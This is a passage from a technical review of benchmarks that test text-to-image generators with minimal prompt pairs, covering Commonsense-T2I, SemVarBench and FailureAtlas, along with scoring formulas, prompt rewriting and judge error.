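None of these benchmarks reuses MultiMon's pairs or has separate scores for "few" and "many", tense, or intensity. The 2023 failure rates therefore describe only the generators of that time and cannot be used to estimate how often a current system would fail on the same pairs.

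### How prompt rewriting changes a minimal pair

If a language model rewrites both prompts of a minimal pair before image generation, the generator may receive two long descriptions that differ in many ways. "A shelf with a few books" might become "an oak shelf holding three worn novels beside a plant", and "a shelf with many books" might become "a tall library shelf packed with colorful spines". If the second picture has more books, we can't tell whether the generator responded to the number, the word "packed" or the word "library".

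Rewriting a prompt can hide a generator's weakness by removing the difficult wording. If a rewriter changes "a non-red cup" to "a blue cup", the user gets a correct picture, but the generator never has to process the negation. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) does something similar for roles. Its instructions for chase scenes have the language model name the pursuers and the fleeing targets, and specify where the pursuer looks. The generator then receives "a cat chases a dog" and "a dog chases a cat" as two detailed and quite different descriptions.

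Rewriting can also introduce errors. According to Liu and colleagues, a rewrite can read well and still lead to wrong counts, wrong relations or mishandled negations, because the language model has no access to the resulting picture. In their tests with Qwen-Image, using an untrained Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter lowered the score on their benchmark from 62.1 to 55.0 (with Gemini as the judge). A rewriter trained on examples corrected with the help of images raised it to 63.3. A tester can't assume that a rewriter that sticks to the user's intent can only help. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) claims this, but it is a design goal. In the comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, the generator BAGEL's score for scenes with many relations fell from 45.8 to 37.8 when it reasoned about the prompt and rewrote it before drawing.

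The choice of prompt rewriter can matter more than the choice of generator. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on *GenOlympiad* from 14.9 to 33.0, while another rewriter, PromptEnhancer, left it at 15.1. Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 without a rewriter. Hu and colleagues report that with GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose from 13.2 to 24.3 on quantity and precision but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial reasoning.

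The pair is still valid for someone who only wants to know whether a product works, because a user who asks for a few books and gets a full shelf has received a wrong picture, whichever component is to blame. Finding the cause requires the text that the generator received. If a system returns the revised prompts, the tester can check whether the edit survived and what else changed. GPT-Image also lets users choose the model that revises the prompt, and an open-weight generator can run without a rewriter. Alternatively, the tester can take one revised prompt, change only the number of books, and submit both versions with rewriting turned off, so that the generator itself receives a minimal pair.

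Rewriting also makes MultiMon's similarity scores a weaker guide to the final pictures, because the scores compare the tester's original prompts. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.95 may be much less similar after a language model expands them.

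## Commonsense-T2I and SemVarBench: pairs drafted by a language model and screened by people

With MultiMon, people see the pairs only after a generator has made images from them, and labellers found that about 9% of the pairs didn't call for different pictures. Two benchmarks from 2024 involve people earlier. For Commonsense-T2I, experts turned GPT-4's drafts into 150 pairs. For SemVarBench, a language model wrote about 48,000 candidate samples, and annotators decided which to keep.

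### Prompts that leave out the answer

Fu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense-T2I Challenge*, built their benchmark from pairs of prompts such as "a lightbulb without electricity" and "a lightbulb with electricity". The first calls for a dark bulb and the second for a glowing one, but neither prompt mentions light, so a generator can draw everything in the prompt and still get the picture wrong. Each pair comes with descriptions of the two expected pictures, so a judge can compare an image with "the lightbulb is unlit" instead of working out the answer from the prompt.

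GPT-4 drafted the examples in steps. Fu and colleagues gave it a category of everyday knowledge and asked for facts that a picture can show, such as "butter melts when heated". Milk turning sour outside the fridge doesn't qualify, because sour milk looks much like fresh milk. For each fact, GPT-4 then named the subject and the expected result, and described a situation that would produce it, such as butter in a hot pan. Finally, it wrote a counter-example by slightly changing the subject or the action.

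The experts used these drafts only for ideas. They reworded prompts that gave the answer away and kept the difference between the two prompts as small as possible. They also corrected GPT-4's descriptions of the expected images. For "a mirror in a room without light", GPT-4 described a mirror that reflects nothing, and the experts changed this to a barely visible room.

The two expected pictures had to exclude each other, as the argument from erroneous agreement requires, and this is easier to check from the written descriptions than from the prompts. "The candles are lit" obviously conflicts with "the candles are extinguished", but a reader has to know the custom to see the conflict between "a birthday cake before making a wish" and "a birthday cake after making a wish".

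The pairs fall into five categories. The paper gives their shares as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of pairs:

| Category | Pairs | Example prompt | Expected picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | 49 | "A hot cup of water in winter" | Steam rises |
| Human practices | 45 | "A person eating a burger" | The person eats with their hands |
| Daily items | 21 | "A phone with a drained battery" | The screen is dark |
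| Animal behaviors | 18 | "A penguin sliding on ice" | The penguin slides on its belly |
| Biological laws | 17 | "Oak trees during winter" | The branches have no leaves |

Everyday knowledge has exceptions; some people eat burgers with a knife and fork, for example. The experts therefore estimated how many of ten generated images should show the expected result, and discarded examples that scored below 7. If both prompts in a pair scored 7, a generator that varied its pictures realistically would match both descriptions only 49% of the time. A generator that always drew the typical case could reach 100%, so the benchmark partly rewards drawing typical cases. Fu and colleagues don't report how many pairs scored only 7.

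### Both pictures have to be right

A generator gets credit for a pair only if both pictures are correct. Let fit(I, D) be 1 if picture I matches description D and 0 if it doesn't. The pair counts as solved if

fit(I₁, D₁) + fit(I₂, D₂) − fit(I₁, D₂) − fit(I₂, D₁) = 2

A generator passes a pair only when each picture matches its own description and not the other. Suppose it draws a glowing bulb for both prompts, but the first prompt describes a bulb without electricity. The sum is 0 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the generator fails the pair. If we scored the pictures separately, it would get 50%, even though it drew a glowing bulb both times.

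Such a generator can still score above zero on pairs, because its pictures may vary from run to run. If it draws a glowing bulb with probability p for either prompt, and a dark one otherwise, it solves the pair with probability p × (1 − p). This is 9% when p is 0.9 and is never above 25%. A score well above 25% therefore shows that a generator responds to at least some of the edits. A score near 25% doesn't prove this, but a generator that ignored every edit would probably score much lower, because it would usually draw one of the two pictures more often than the other.

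### Scores in 2024 and since

Fu and colleagues generated four images per prompt and had two of the paper's authors judge each pair. DALL-E 3 solved 48.92% of the pairs, Stable Diffusion XL 24.92% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 18.83%. DALL-E 3 mostly succeeded with animals and plants but often failed when a common object was in an uncommon state, such as an unlit bulb or a fully melted ice cream.

When the researchers turned off DALL-E 3's usual prompt expansion, its score fell to 34.00%, so the expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points.

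People judged only these four set-ups. For the other generators, Fu and colleagues used model judges, which decide in place of a person whether an image matches. GPT-4o's scores were close to the human ones, at 48.83% for DALL-E 3 and 25.17% for Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP was a poor judge. It always chooses one of the two descriptions, so it would pass 25% of pairs by choosing at random. With ordinary prompting, every open generator scored between 23% and 28% under CLIP.

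Later scores also depend on the judge and on how much help the generator gets:

| Generator and set-up | Judge | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | People | 24.92% |
| DALL-E 3, with its usual prompt expansion | People | 48.92% |
| FLUX Schnell | GPT-4o | 24.4% |
| FLUX Schnell, prompts expanded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50.7% |
| FLUX Schnell, expanded prompts and tuning | GPT-4o | 62.0% |
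| MetaQuery-L | CLIP | 28.83% |
| MetaQuery-L, with a negative prompt | CLIP | 57.67% |

The FLUX results come from *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025), which tunes a generator's weights using feedback from a vision-language model that checks the images for the expected detail. The 62.0% is an average that weights the five categories equally, even though physical laws have almost three times as many pairs as biological laws. Counting every pair equally, as Fu and colleagues did, lowers it to 58.0%.

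MetaQuery-L, from *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (2025), connects a language model to an image generator. Its score of 57.67% is higher than DALL-E 3's, but CLIP was the judge, and the generator also received a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should avoid. Fu and colleagues had earlier used the other prompt in each pair as the negative prompt, which raised Stable Diffusion XL's score from 26% to 45% with CLIP as the judge but only from 25% to 32% with GPT-4o. An ordinary user wouldn't supply the opposite of what they want, so scores obtained this way also don't show how a generator handles a single prompt.

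The best evidence on the newest generators comes from a related benchmark by Li and colleagues, the comparison of 38 generators mentioned earlier. It separately scores content that the prompt states and content that the generator has to infer. FLUX.1-dev scored 48.6 for stated content and 39.0 for inferred content, FLUX.2-dev scored 84.7 and 54.2, and Nano Banana Pro scored 89.7 and 82.7. Current generators are far better at inference than those of 2024, but FLUX.2-dev improved much more on stated content than on inferred content.

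### A third sentence that should change nothing

Pair scoring can't detect a generator that changes its picture with every rewording, even one that keeps the meaning. Such a generator might correctly draw "an old person kisses a young person" and "a young person kisses an old person", but wrongly show the young person kissing the old one when given "a young person is kissed by an old person", which means the same as the first prompt.

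SemVarBench, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, detects this with equivalent rewordings. Each sample has an anchor sentence, a reordering that changes its meaning, and a control sentence that rewords the anchor but keeps its meaning.

Zhu and colleagues had people turn the 171 Winoground pairs that suit image generation into templates. "A bird eats a snake", for example, becomes a noun, a verb and another noun. GPT-3.5 filled in the templates to create anchors, then swapped words according to a fixed rule. Without such rules, language models tend to reuse familiar combinations or write a passive sentence that means the same as the original. For the control sentence, GPT-3.5 could use the passive, exchange two phrases joined by "and", or paraphrase slightly.

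Controls of this kind can also test the tools that score images. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) changes images or captions in ways that should leave the match between them intact, and checks whether automatic scores move. To confirm that the changes were harmless, three annotators looked at each of 480 items, and a majority accepted both versions in 467. If a score shifts on one of those 467, the scoring tool is probably at fault.

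### The SemVarEffect score

Zhu and colleagues measure a generator's response to meaning with a score called SemVarEffect. It uses an alignment score S(T, I), which measures from 0 to 1 how well picture I matches sentence T. Half of S(T, I) is for the right objects and half for the right relations between them.

Call the anchor sentence A, the sentence with the changed meaning C and the sentence that keeps the meaning K. The generator draws pictures a, c and k for them. The calculation has three steps:

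response to changed meaning = |S(A, c) − S(A, a)| + |S(C, c) − S(C, a)|

response to kept meaning = |S(A, k) − S(A, a)| + |S(K, k) − S(K, a)|

SemVarEffect = response to changed meaning − response to kept meaning

Each term compares how well two pictures fit the same sentence. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so only the size of the difference matters, not which picture fits better.

Suppose a correct picture scores 1 and a picture with the right people in the wrong roles scores 0.5. A generator that draws the same picture for every prompt has a = c = k, so every difference is 0 and SemVarEffect is 0. For an ideal generator, the response to changed meaning is |0.5 − 1| + |1 − 0.5| = 1 and the response to kept meaning is |1 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 0, so SemVarEffect is 1.

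Two other imaginary generators show what the score can and can't detect. The last two columns give the average alignment of the three pictures with their own sentences, and whether the generator would pass pair scoring on the first two sentences.

| Generator | Response to changed meaning | Response to kept meaning | SemVarEffect | Average alignment | Passes pair scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
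| Draws the anchor's picture every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Swaps the roles at every rewording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Always gets the roles backwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| Draws every sentence correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |

The first row shows why average alignment can be misleading. A generator that ignores word order still scores 0.83, because it makes the same picture for all three sentences, and that picture fits two of them and has the right objects for the third.

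The generator that swaps roles at every rewording passes pair scoring, and its error shows up only with the control sentence. A generator that always gets the roles backwards still receives full marks on SemVarEffect, because its pictures change exactly when the meaning does. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a generator that treats oranges as blue and bananas as green. They recommend reading SemVarEffect together with average alignment.

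Even a perfect generator won't always score 1, because a reordering may leave some relations unchanged. If "a man in a purple shirt is carrying a brown suitcase" becomes "a man in a brown shirt is carrying a purple suitcase", the man is still carrying the suitcase. When one of three equally weighted relations stays the same, the highest possible score is about 0.67. Zhu and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as a sign that the pictures vary with meaning.

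### From 48,000 samples to 11,454

Zhu and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for a valid sample, in four groups. The sentences must make sense, which rules out "a bridge builds an engineer". They must describe something a still picture can show, so they can't compare the speeds of a fish and a wave. Pictures of the anchor and its reordering must look clearly different. Scenes and characters must remain recognisable, which might exclude a library with more shelves than books.

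A language model first checked all 48,000 samples and gave a confidence score with each answer. The researchers removed a sample only if the model rejected it with confidence above 0.8, which left about 27,000. Two of 15 annotators then independently reviewed each remaining sample, and one of three experts decided when they disagreed. According to the appendix, 11,479 samples were left after this review and the removal of duplicates, but the final benchmark has 11,454.

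More than half of the samples that passed the automatic check were therefore invalid or duplicates. The language model may have rejected some of these, since the filter also let through samples that the model had rejected with lower confidence. But Zhu and colleagues found the model's checks too inaccurate to replace people, and they name the cost of manual verification as the main limit on the benchmark's size. They don't report how many good samples the filter removed.

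The human review seems to have worked well, since two experts who rechecked 100 of the accepted samples considered 99 valid. Some doubtful samples were still accepted. In one of the paper's examples, the first prompt describes a heavy bag on a hook and a light bag on a table, and the second swaps the two bags, but a picture can hardly show which bag is heavier.

The paper gives the size of the test set as both 648 and 684 samples. It also gives two sizes for the training set, 10,806 and 10,770, so either test size can fit the total of 11,454. The correct test size is almost certainly 684. The paper reports that 82.75% of the test samples belong to one category, 14.77% to two and 2.49% to three. For 684 samples, that means 566, 101 and 17 samples, which together have 819 category labels, matching the paper's count. For 648 samples, the same percentages don't give whole numbers.

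Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose hard test samples. They generated images for the candidates with leading generators such as DALL-E 3, flagged candidates with alignment scores below 0.7, and preferred those that several generators got wrong. They kept at most 50 per category. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often generators fail on ordinary sentences. The selection may also bias the results against DALL-E 3 in particular, because the samples were chosen partly based on its failures.

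### High alignment, little response to meaning

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 generators with one image per sentence and used four model judges. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Generator | Average alignment | Response to changed meaning | Response to kept meaning | SemVarEffect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
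| FLUX.1-dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The best SemVarEffect is 0.20, although the same generators have alignment scores of about 0.8. As with the first imaginary generator, a generator can score 0.8 on alignment even if word order has no effect on its images.

Without the control sentence, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 score almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.36. Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures changed almost as much when the meaning stayed the same, so subtracting the control score removes nearly all of its apparent response to meaning. More of DALL-E 3's response remains because its pictures changed less on the control.

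With only one image per sentence, some of the measured response to a rewording that keeps the meaning may come from the seed rather than the wording. Running the anchor sentence twice would measure this effect, but Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison. The control sentences, which keep the anchor's meaning, also differ from it more in wording than the contrasting sentences, which change its meaning. The average edit distance from the anchor (the number of small edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) is 32 for the control sentences and 13 for the contrasting ones. A generator sensitive to wording would therefore react more strongly to the control, which would lower the generator's SemVarEffect.

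Scores also depend on the judge. CogView-3-Plus scored 0.20 with GPT-4o and 0.10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Individual samples can get impossible values such as 1.11 or −0.93, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poor images or wrong judgments. Three people rated 20 samples for each of four generators. Their ratings gave CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2 a SemVarEffect of 0.19 each, close to GPT-4o's result, but DALL-E 3 only 0.03 and Midjourney 6 −0.12. The human ratings support the conclusion that the scores are low, but 20 samples per generator are too few to rank the generators.

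#### Colors are easier than roles

Generators handled colors much better than relations. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 scored 0.37 for color, and CogView-3-Plus and FLUX.1-dev both scored 0.35. The paper's text gives color scores above 0.4 for many generators, but its table has none that high. Across all relations, such as locations, actions and directions, Ideogram 2 averaged only 0.07. For direction it scored −0.02, which means its pictures changed slightly more when the prompt's meaning stayed the same than when it changed.

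A separate test shows how much a generator's biases affect its results. Zhu and colleagues generated 30 images each of "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", both of which happen in real life. DALL-E 3 got the first right 21 times and the second 4 times. CogView-3-Plus got 8 and 0 right. DALL-E 3's average is 42%, but if the images are independent, it would get both prompts right only about 9% of the time.

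### What training improved and what it damaged

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve Stable Diffusion XL with examples from the training set. They trained either the text encoder or the drawing network and left the other unchanged. They also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator on sentences paired with good pictures, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a good and a bad picture for the same sentence and trains the generator to favor the good one.

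The table gives SemVarEffect before and after training, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Category | Before | Fine-tuned drawing network | Fine-tuned text encoder | DPO on drawing network | DPO on text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Absolute location | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Height | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Direction | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

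Training raised the score in only 6 of the 16 cases, four of them for color. The generator's response to changed meaning grew in 13 cases, but its response to kept meaning also grew in 13. The worst result was for height, after DPO on the text encoder. The response to changed meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.40, while the response to kept meaning rose from 0.23 to 0.53. The generator had become more like the imaginary one that reacts to every rewording, yet this could have looked like progress on a test with only contrasting pairs.

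Average alignment could be misleading in the same way. For direction, the researchers repeated the evaluation with several sets of images, and the average rose after training in some of them. In one set, the score for anchor sentences rose from 0.77 to 0.84, while the scores for both kinds of rewording fell slightly. The generator had improved on the anchor sentences but not at distinguishing them from their rewordings.

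Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between categories to the amount of training data, since there were about 4,400 training candidates for color and only 200 to 300 for height and direction. Loosening the quality requirements to get more examples didn't help with height or direction.

More balanced training examples weren't enough to fix roles either. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion XL on 80 pictures of a dog chasing a cat and 80 of the reverse, then tested it on a mouse with a cat and a bull with a man. Across the four new prompts, correct pictures rose from 5 to 15 out of 120, and pictures with the roles reversed rose from 6 to 19. The generator drew more chases after training, but when both participants appeared, it got the roles wrong more often than right. A lack of pictures showing the unusual direction therefore can't be the whole explanation.

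### Failures that arise after the text encoder

Zhu and colleagues argue that a better text encoder isn't sufficient, because some generators produce similar pictures even though their encoders separate the sentences. PixArt, which uses a version of T5, had a SemVarEffect score of only 0.03, and Kolors, which uses the language model ChatGLM, scored only 0.01. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.10, although the similarity between its text embeddings hardly changed from one kind of rewording to the other.

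The comparison with FLUX.1-dev is weaker than it looks. Its encoder combines CLIP and T5, but the paper lists its embedding as 768 numbers, the size of CLIP's vector alone. The measured similarity therefore probably leaves out T5, and FLUX.1-dev may have had just as much information as PixArt. DeepFloyd, PixArt, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev all use a T5 encoder of about the same size, yet they score between 0.03 and 0.10. Something other than the T5 encoder must account for the difference, which could be the drawing network, the training data or both. FLUX.1-dev's drawing network is about 20 times as large as PixArt's.

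The training experiment gives more direct evidence because it fine-tuned only the drawing network and left the text encoder unchanged. The score for color rose from 0.08 to 0.18, so the encoder's output must already have contained information about which color belonged to which object, and the drawing network had failed to use it. This agrees with the earlier finding that simple classifiers can recover such attributes from CLIP's text embeddings. Training the drawing network didn't help with height or direction, so those results don't show which component is at fault.

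DALL-E 3's mistakes on Commonsense-T2I suggest a problem at the same stage. Fu and colleagues looked at the expanded prompts behind some wrong pictures. In two of the four cases they show, the expanded prompt stated exactly what the picture should contain, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. *Dual-Process Image Generation* also has examples in which FLUX fails despite an explicit prompt, and suggests that the training data may contain too few pictures of uncommon phenomena.

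How the encoder is connected to the drawing network also matters. *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* compares two ways of linking the same language model to a generator. The first passes on the model's embeddings of the prompt, as with an ordinary text encoder. The second adds trainable inputs to the language model and passes on what the model computes for them. With CLIP as the judge, the second solved 57.67% of the Commonsense-T2I pairs and the first 52.83%, although both had the same knowledge available in the language model. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) likewise attributes weak results on knowledge-heavy prompts to using a language model only as a text encoder.

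The encoder still matters. Fu and colleagues found that generators based on Stable Diffusion did badly on pairs with similar CLIP embeddings and better on pairs with distant ones. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) give stronger evidence in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, because they changed only the encoder. They trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium so that a plain prompt would have the same effect on the drawing network as a version expanded by a language model. For "a cherry tree in winter", the expanded version adds bare branches and snow.

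On five benchmarks that require inference, prompt expansion raised the share of requirements that the images met from 37.7% to 50.8%. The retrained encoder achieved 41% of this gain without prompt expansion or any change to the drawing network, so some of the original failures must have come from the original encoder not supplying what the prompt implied. Even with expanded prompts, the images missed about half of the requirements. Some expansions may have left out the implied detail, and in other cases the drawing network may have failed to draw it.

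## FailureAtlas: searching for the smallest prompt that fails

Commonsense-T2I and SemVarBench rely on people to check every pair, which limits their size. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves almost all of the work to models. Its program starts with a prompt for one object, such as "a tomato", and adds one attribute at a time until the generator fails. The last prompt that worked and the first that failed form a minimal pair. If "a tomato" works and "a pink tomato" doesn't, "pink" is the likely cause of the failure.

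### How the search works

Chen and colleagues used a language model to help gather 758 objects and 437 attributes, and removed implausible combinations. The attributes include colors, materials, numbers, actions, viewpoints and backgrounds. Fixed templates turn each combination into a prompt, such as "An image of a wolf made of stone, jumping". A language model then corrects the grammar, such as changing "2 cat" to "two cats", without adding details.

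The generator draws 25 images for each prompt, and a model judge answers multiple-choice questions about them, one to identify the object and one for each attribute. The options are the right answer, up to five similar alternatives, "Others", and "Can not answer" for distorted or ambiguous objects. A prompt fails if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

The program's success rates are easy to misread because it counts answers, not images. SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, has a success rate of 50% for "an oval cake". Most likely, all 25 images showed a cake but none was oval, which gives 25 right answers out of 50. The rate can't mean that half of the cakes were oval, since 25 is an odd number. Seven of the 24 failures that Chen and colleagues illustrate have a rate of exactly 50%.

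The same rule makes the test stricter for objects than for attributes. An object on its own fails if 6 of the 25 images are wrong. If the generator always draws the object correctly, a prompt with one attribute passes even when the attribute is wrong in 10 images, because 40 of the 50 answers are still right.

### What kind of pair this produces

Like "a dog" and "a brown dog", the prompts "a tomato" and "a pink tomato" don't exclude each other. The argument from erroneous agreement therefore doesn't apply, and the judge has to compare each image with its prompt. The pair still helps locate the problem, since it suggests that the generator can draw a tomato but can't make it pink. A tester who wants prompts that exclude each other can add the usual color and compare "a red tomato" with "a pink tomato".

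Chen and colleagues also tried the search on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-dev. One failure they describe in these models, confusing "a gold bridge" with "the golden bridge", is close to an ordinary erroneous agreement.

### Pruning and the cost of drawing images

The 437 attributes form 95,266 pairs, so each object has 1 + 437 + 95,266 possible prompts with at most two attributes. That comes to about 72.5 million prompts for all 758 objects. Removing implausible combinations lowers this number, and pruning lowers it further by skipping every longer prompt that contains one that has already failed. For example, if a generator can't draw a screwdriver, the program doesn't test it on a wooden screwdriver.

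For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program tested 439,467 of the 72.5 million prompts, or 0.6%. This still required about 11 million images, which would take one graphics card 127 days at one second per image. SDXL Turbo needed 26 million images because it passed more of the short prompts, but it generates each image in one step, compared with 50 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. MultiMon's search of MS-COCO needed 1.2 million text encodings and no images, but it yields only suspicious pairs, while every failure in FailureAtlas is based on 25 images.

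Users who don't need a complete list of failures can save time with a predictor, a small neural network that estimates a prompt's success rate from the text embeddings of its object and attributes. The predictor learns from results as they come in, and the program tests the prompts with the lowest predicted rates first. Among Stable Diffusion 1.5's prompts with two attributes, the program found 10,000 failures after testing about 12,500 prompts. About 44% of these two-attribute prompts failed overall, so testing in random order would have required about 22,700. The predictor made the search about 1.8 times as fast. The gain was nearly the same for 50,000 failures, which took about 65,000 prompts. The predictor doesn't speed up a complete search, because the program has to test every prompt.

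The search also requires more images as generators improve, because pruning starts only after a failure. A generator that never failed would have to draw 25 images for every plausible combination.

### Why the better generator has more failures

The program found 247,430 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo. This doesn't mean that SDXL Turbo is worse. The table separates the prompts by length, with the figures for short prompts calculated by subtraction:

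| | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tested | Failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone or with one attribute | 135,574 | about 113,700 (84%) | 150,928 | 108,202 (72%) |
| Object with two attributes | 303,893 | about 133,700 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo failed less often at both levels. Its total number of failures is higher because it passed more short prompts, which gave the program nearly three times as many long ones to test. A generator that couldn't draw any of the objects would have only 758 failures, since the program would never add an attribute. The failure rates are a better comparison than the totals, but still imperfect, because the program tested the two generators on different prompts.

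The totals also count combinations, not kinds of failure. If a generator has trouble with square objects, "a square camera", "a square shield" and hundreds of similar prompts can each count as a failure. MultiMon would describe all of them in one sentence, so its 14 kinds and these 247,430 combinations measure different things.

The search is also limited to one object with at most two attributes. It can find wrong colors, shapes and numbers, but not errors in how two objects relate, such as a cat that should be chasing a dog but isn't, or a lamp on the wrong side of a table.

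### Is the failing prompt really the smallest?

Programmers use a similar method, called delta debugging, to find the part of a program that causes an error. It works in the opposite direction, removing parts from a failing program for as long as the error remains. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) gives the example of an eight-line program that prints "Line 10" where it should print "Line 7". After 28 steps, only two lines remain. One prints the wrong number, and the other remains because the program can't run without it, much as an attribute needs an object.

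*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* defines a failing case as minimal if no smaller part of it fails. If "a pink tomato" fails, it is minimal if "a tomato" passes. For a failing prompt with two attributes to be minimal, the object must pass on its own and with each attribute separately.

Pruning also assumes what Tao and Xue call monotonicity: anything that contains a failing part also fails. They note that this doesn't always hold for programs. It doesn't always hold for prompts either, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute can make a prompt easier, as in "a red strawberry". If the generator fails on "a strawberry" but would succeed on "a red strawberry", the search skips the longer prompt and misses the success. It also misses any new failure that appears when another attribute is added to the red strawberry. "A strawberry" is then the shortest failing prompt,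 but it doesn't explain the results for longer ones.

The scoring rule can have the same effect even if the strawberries don't improve. Suppose 19 of 25 images show a recognisable strawberry. The success rate is 76%, so the prompt fails. If the generator again draws 19 recognisable strawberries for "a red strawberry" and the judge confirms the color in 24 images, 43 of the 50 answers are right. The rate rises to 86% and the prompt passes.

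Such cases seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues tested longer versions of 1,000 combinations that SDXL Turbo had failed on, and over 98% of the longer versions also failed. This is good support for pruning, with two limitations. First, if the 1,000 were a random sample, about three quarters of them already had two attributes, so their longer versions had three and lay outside the search. Second, the same judge scored both the shorter and longer versions, so if it can't recognise an attribute, it will reject both for the same mistaken reason.

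### What the judge's errors do to the results

People checked the judge's accuracy, but not the failures it found. Chen and colleagues generated five images for each object and attribute and compared the judge's answers with human judgments. Agreement was 96% for objects. For attributes, the 2025 version of the paper gives 84% in the main text and 86% in the appendix.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for how such errors change a measured success rate:

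measured rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If both are 84%, the measured rate is 0.68 × true rate + 0.16. A measured rate of 80% then means that the generator draws the attribute correctly about 94% of the time, and a generator that never made a mistake would have a measured rate of 84%.

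The complete score is less sensitive than this because it also includes the question about the object, which the judge answers more reliably. The next table shows how often the generator has to be right for a prompt to reach 80%. For prompts with attributes, it assumes the object is always correct.

| Prompt | With a perfect judge | With 96% accuracy on objects and 84% on attributes |
|---|---|---|
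| Object alone | Object right in 80% of images | 83% |
| Object with one attribute | Attribute right in 60% | 71% |
| Object with two attributes | Each attribute right in 70% | 82% |

These figures still assume that the judge is as likely to accept a wrong attribute as to reject a correct one, and an agreement rate of 84% can't confirm that. A lenient judge might accept 96% of correct attributes and 28% of wrong ones, while a strict judge might accept 72% of correct attributes and 4% of wrong ones. If half of the images were correct, people would agree with either judge 84% of the time. For a prompt with one attribute, the lenient judge would lower the required rate from 71% to 53%, and the strict one would raise it to 88%.

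The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across attributes. If the judge wrongly accepted 16% of all missing attributes, a generator that never drew an oval cake would usually score about 56%, not 50%. The repeated scores of exactly 50% suggest the judge is nearly perfect for some clear attributes, so it must be much worse for others. Chen and colleagues found the lowest agreement for temperature, hardness and visual density, which they call visually ambiguous. If the judge recognised an attribute less than 64% of the time, even a perfect generator would tend to fail every prompt that added only that attribute, which could produce hundreds of false failures.

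Some of these prompts may have no right picture. A hard pillow can look just like a soft one, the same problem as with the wind turbines. MultiMon's labellers could reject such a prompt pair, but FailureAtlas only removes implausible combinations, and a hard pillow is plausible. "Can not answer" doesn't solve the problem because it counts as a wrong answer. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues instead leave a task out of the score if their program can't reliably locate the relevant objects in an image.

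Chance adds further errors. Chen and colleagues consider 25 images enough because additional ones changed the success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points on average. But each additional image tends to change the average less, so a small change doesn't show that the average is accurate. For an object that the generator draws correctly 80% of the time, the standard error with 25 images is 8 percentage points. Even with a perfect judge, an object with a true success rate of 85% would be counted as a failure about 16% of the time.

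We can't correct the totals for these errors without knowing how many prompts scored close to 80%. A prompt at 30% would probably fail under any reasonable judge, while one at 78% might not. Pruning also makes it unclear whether the totals are too high or too low. A false failure adds one to the total but can hide many real failures, since rejecting a single object removes up to 95,703 longer prompts. A false pass has the opposite effect, because the program goes on to test longer prompts it should have skipped.

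The 247,430 combinations are therefore best treated as candidate failures. People could check the images for 200 randomly chosen combinations to estimate what share are real failures, with a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. A tester who repeats the search on newer generators would also need to check the judge again, because a fixed judge can fail to keep up with them, as *GenEval 2* argues (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

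### Are rare training examples to blame?

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of Stable Diffusion 1.5's failures in its training data. They counted how often each object and attribute occurred in a random sample of one million items from LAION-2B-en, a collection of over two billion images with English captions. On average, the objects and attributes that caused failures were rarer than the rest.

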